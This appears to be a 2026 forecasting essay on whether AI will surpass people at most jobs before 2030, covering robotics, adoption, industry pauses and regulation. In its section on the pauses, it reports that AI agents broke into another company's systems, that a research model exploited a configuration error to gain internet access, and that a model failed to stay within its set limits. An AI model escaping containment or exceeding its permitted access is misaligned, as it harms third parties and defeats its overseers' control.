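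If Erdil is right about 2027, AI would have about two years to go from doing laundry to doing most of the work in the physical economy. As a rough comparison, AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks took about two years to grow from four minutes to nearly two hours, and AI was still far from replacing programmers. If robots improve as quickly after 2027, by the end of 2029 they might tidy a house or assemble furniture fairly often, but they would still fail at most skilled trades. To do better, they would have to improve faster than software agents did, without the same supply of ready-made data. A large speed-up in AI research might make this possible, which is why Kokotajlo's forecast for physical work depends heavily on the intelligence explosion.

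The number of robots required depends on whether AI has to do the work or only be able to do it. If ability is enough, a few machines that between them did each task better than people in fair tests would satisfy the definition. The machines could differ, because the definition applies to the AI, not its body, and one AI could control a surgical arm, a digger and a kitchen robot. But success in a laboratory arranged for the robot wouldn't be evidence that it can outperform a plumber, who works in a different bathroom every day.

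If AI has to do the work, reaching 90% of American jobs would mean taking over all the remote jobs and 84% of the jobs that people can't do from home, which is around 78 million more. A robot that never stopped could work about four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so the United States alone would need roughly 19 million robots, plus extra to allow for repairs and for restaurants that close at night. Even an intelligence explosion in 2028 would leave little time to build the robot factories before 2030.

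Some investors are more optimistic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs an investment fund, expects AI-driven robots to be able to mine gold from asteroids by about 2030, according to the Bulgarian news report *Изтекло писмо разбуни инвеститорите* (2026). Elon Musk supports the long-term vision but not the timing. The economist Ben Golub thinks Aschenbrenner underestimates how expensive and difficult it will be to deploy robots quickly. Golub's objection is strong if many robots are needed, but much weaker if a few capable ones are enough.

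### When slow adoption says something about ability

At the end of 2025, people used AI to help with only about 5.7% of work tasks, but that doesn't mean AI couldn't do the rest. A bank may ban AI for legal reasons, and a small builder may never have tried it.

Rejection of AI is stronger evidence about its ability when the people rejecting its results gave it proper tools and had good reason to want it to succeed. Epoch AI's test of AI on its own staff's tasks is a good example. If many firms bought agents, gave them access to their systems and then went back to hiring people for the same tasks, that would also be evidence about ability. A survey of only whether firms use AI can't show whether the firms that don't use it gave it a proper trial first.

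A large increase in one kind of output, such as code, can produce a much smaller improvement overall. Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in the code its engineers ship, but METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. The gap reflects a limit of AI's ability if the extra code is verbose or solves unimportant problems. But it could be just as large with AI that is excellent at programming, if good code has to wait for chips to run experiments.

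In a 2023 discussion with Habryka and colleagues, Cotra said AI products had arrived about two years later than she had imagined. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies would move, but said this would delay AGI by only a few years. He also argued that companies could use new abilities internally much sooner than they could release them in public products. Anthropic's heavy use of its own models supports this argument.

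If Narayanan is right that AI must learn unusual cases inside organisations, slow adoption will also slow AI's improvement. A hospital that keeps AI off its wards doesn't produce the experience AI needs to learn to work there. Some of the experience needed by 2029 would have to come from firms that adopt AI in 2027 and 2028, while it still makes costly mistakes.

Patel also thinks AI hasn't changed most jobs partly because it still lacks some abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he tells a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress he describes that weak learning still holds models back. He adds that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will help researchers remove these limits. Like Kokotajlo, he is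 predicting a change in what AI can do, so disappointing results from today's systems count against his forecast only if the limits remain as AI research speeds up.

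## How the 2026 pauses in AI development affect the date

The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace human researchers (SAR) in 2027, but only if nobody deliberately slows development much. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work, and the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace. So far the pauses have delayed development by weeks, and as of early December no law or international agreement limited how fast companies could develop AI. A coordinated slowdown of a year or two would matter far more, because it could delay superintelligence until 2030 or later even if the fastest forecasts are otherwise right.

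### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

OpenAI's first pauses followed an incident in July, when its AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, as it reported in *Path to Astra*.

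On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the models now train without internet access.

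In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, so the public got a new model at most about seven weeks later than planned.

Anthropic's pauses were partial too. In a post of 31 August, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue. Anthropic is using the time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably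 it behaves as its developers intend). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capabilities research.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic had also told investors about the delay in October, five weeks before Amodei's announcement. The blog still argues that some delay occurred, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers noticed little.

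Anthropic has since paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The pause needn't delay reaching the 90% threshold, because an unreleased model could also meet it.

### Calls for a wider slowdown

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means to slow AI development, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that each company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

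On 12 September, Amodei went further, arguing that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time for safety research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. It explains that slowing down doesn't mean halting training. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

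The main result was a voluntary accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's essay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore asks Congress for binding rules, though he still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Most of his proposals concern risk assessments, audits and access for evaluators. Two would affect the date more directly. One would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones. The other would let the government block training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold without corresponding improvements in safety.

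He proposes no values for these thresholds, so the second rule could cause no delay or a very long one. The AI Futures Project would prefer a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would slow them whether or not a regulator judged a particular model dangerous.

On the day Amodei's second essay was published, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans superintelligence may become. Such limits might not affect this forecast, because AI could outperform ordinary workers at 90% of tasks while staying well below the limits.

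### How much the measures delay AI

Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because other research continues, and a training run that starts later can use better methods.

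The waiting period would cause a longer delay. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement in the models from January 2027, SAR would arrive about two months later, and TED-AI, which matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, would arrive 3.5 to five months later. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, which would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four weeks if it stayed in force throughout. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

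A waiting period slows research more as progress speeds up, because the model researchers have to use falls further behind the newest one. A model that is 75 days old is about 87% as capable as the newest one if AI's capability doubles every year, but only about 42% as capable if it doubles every two months. However, a company could weaken the rule by calling each improvement too small to require a wait.

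Permanent safeguards can also slow development. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the model use it monitors. If that applied to all its work, the same chips would do about 17% less. If the company's computing capacity grew at the recent worldwide rate for AI, 3.3-fold a year, it would make up the loss in about eight weeks, a one-time delay.

### What a delay of one or two years would do

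If SAR would otherwise arrive in November 2027, a delay of one to two years would move it to between November 2028 and November 2029. Automated researchers would then have one to 13 months before 2030 to produce AI that is better than people at other work. Thirteen months might be enough for remote work, but hardly enough to develop robots that could do most physical jobs.

For any forecast, losing a year of development lowers the chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2029 to what it would otherwise have been by the end of 2028. The table applies this to three forecasts, each for a different milestone.

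| Forecast | No delay | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: TED-AI | 69–94% | 55–86% | 35–65% |
| Scott Alexander: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 32% | 29% | 25% |
| Ege Erdil: intelligence explosion | 23% | 20% | 11% |

Only the last figure in the AI Futures Project's row comes from the project itself. The first two assume a constant chance each month and are probably too high. The other rows are also rough interpolations or extrapolations. A delay most affects the estimates of forecasters who expect a breakthrough within the next three years. Alexander spreads his probability over decades, so even a two-year delay lowers his estimate by only seven percentage points.

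Companies could lose a year of progress just by slowing down. Working at about two thirds of today's speed for the 37 months from December 2026 to the deadline would reduce progress by a year's worth at today's pace, and working at about one third would reduce it by two. If the whole industry's pace has doubled since October 2025, as METR estimates Anthropic's has, returning to the old pace would mean losing about 18 months of progress by the deadline, which is within Amodei's range. Progress wasn't slow in 2024 and early 2025, so a return to that pace might not feel like a slowdown.

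### Why a pause at one company may change little

The first AI to pass the 90% threshold could come from any developer, so if the leader pauses and its rivals continue at the same speed, the date moves back only by the length of the pause or the leader's lead, whichever is shorter. For example, if Anthropic were three months ahead and paused for a year, a rival would pass the threshold three months later than Anthropic would have.

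Freedom Bunker reports Amodei as saying that the top American companies usually stay within a few months of one another, and that Chinese models seldom trail theirs by more than six to 12 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests the gap with China is about seven months. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a two-year pause by every American company might therefore delay the first superintelligent system by only six to 12 months.

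The lag for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is at least as long as the lag for Chinese models if the best open-weight models are Chinese. In a comparison SiliconANGLE reported in September, the three leading open-weight models all came from Chinese companies. Once a developer publishes such a model, no later pause can stop others from building on it.

This calculation may understate the effect of an American pause. Companies that are behind can learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' output, so they would have less to copy if the leaders stopped. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if it is judged by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. Chinese companies also have less access to the best chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*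 reports that the US government tightened its export controls on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. If the controls work, the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead.

Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trained an SAR soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model itself. That could erase a lead of many months almost overnight.

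### Will competition defeat a slowdown?

Huamani and Chan (2026) list competition, profit and Donald Trump's opposition as the main obstacles in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Events since September mostly support this view. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while OpenAI was recovering from its pause and Anthropic was delaying its next pretraining run. Anthropic also went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its new shareholders may be less patient than its founders if a rival pulls ahead. But commercial pressure doesn't always determine what companies do, as OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

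Governments have done little to remove that pressure. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold AI talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder to agree on limits.

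Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement restricts how armies use AI but not its development. The same day, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain the technology, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

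Congress would find it hard to act without Trump. The Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, but he can veto their bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. A law passed under the next president would have less than a year to affect whether superintelligence appears before 2030. Some in the industry would also oppose such a law. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its fixed costs more easily than small ones.

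Safety failures may slow AI development more than politics does. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed incidents, and no law required either pause. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. If models become harder to control as they improve, the companies could have such incidents more often and take longer to recover from them.

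The 2026 pauses were short because OpenAI could fix the flaws it found. An alignment failure might be much harder to repair than a badly configured network. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks of superintelligence very small, and he wants the United States to pause AI research now while it negotiates with China. Amodei promises to stop if he ever concludes that nobody can build AI safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei would recognise that point soon enough, or why he would then stop.

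A serious accident could also change Trump's mind, or make both governments see unlimited competition as the greater danger. Without such an accident, the measures in place at the start of December would probably delay AI by weeks, and Amodei's waiting period would add a few months if it became law. A delay of a year or more would require most American companies to slow down together, and China to slow down too or fall further behind.
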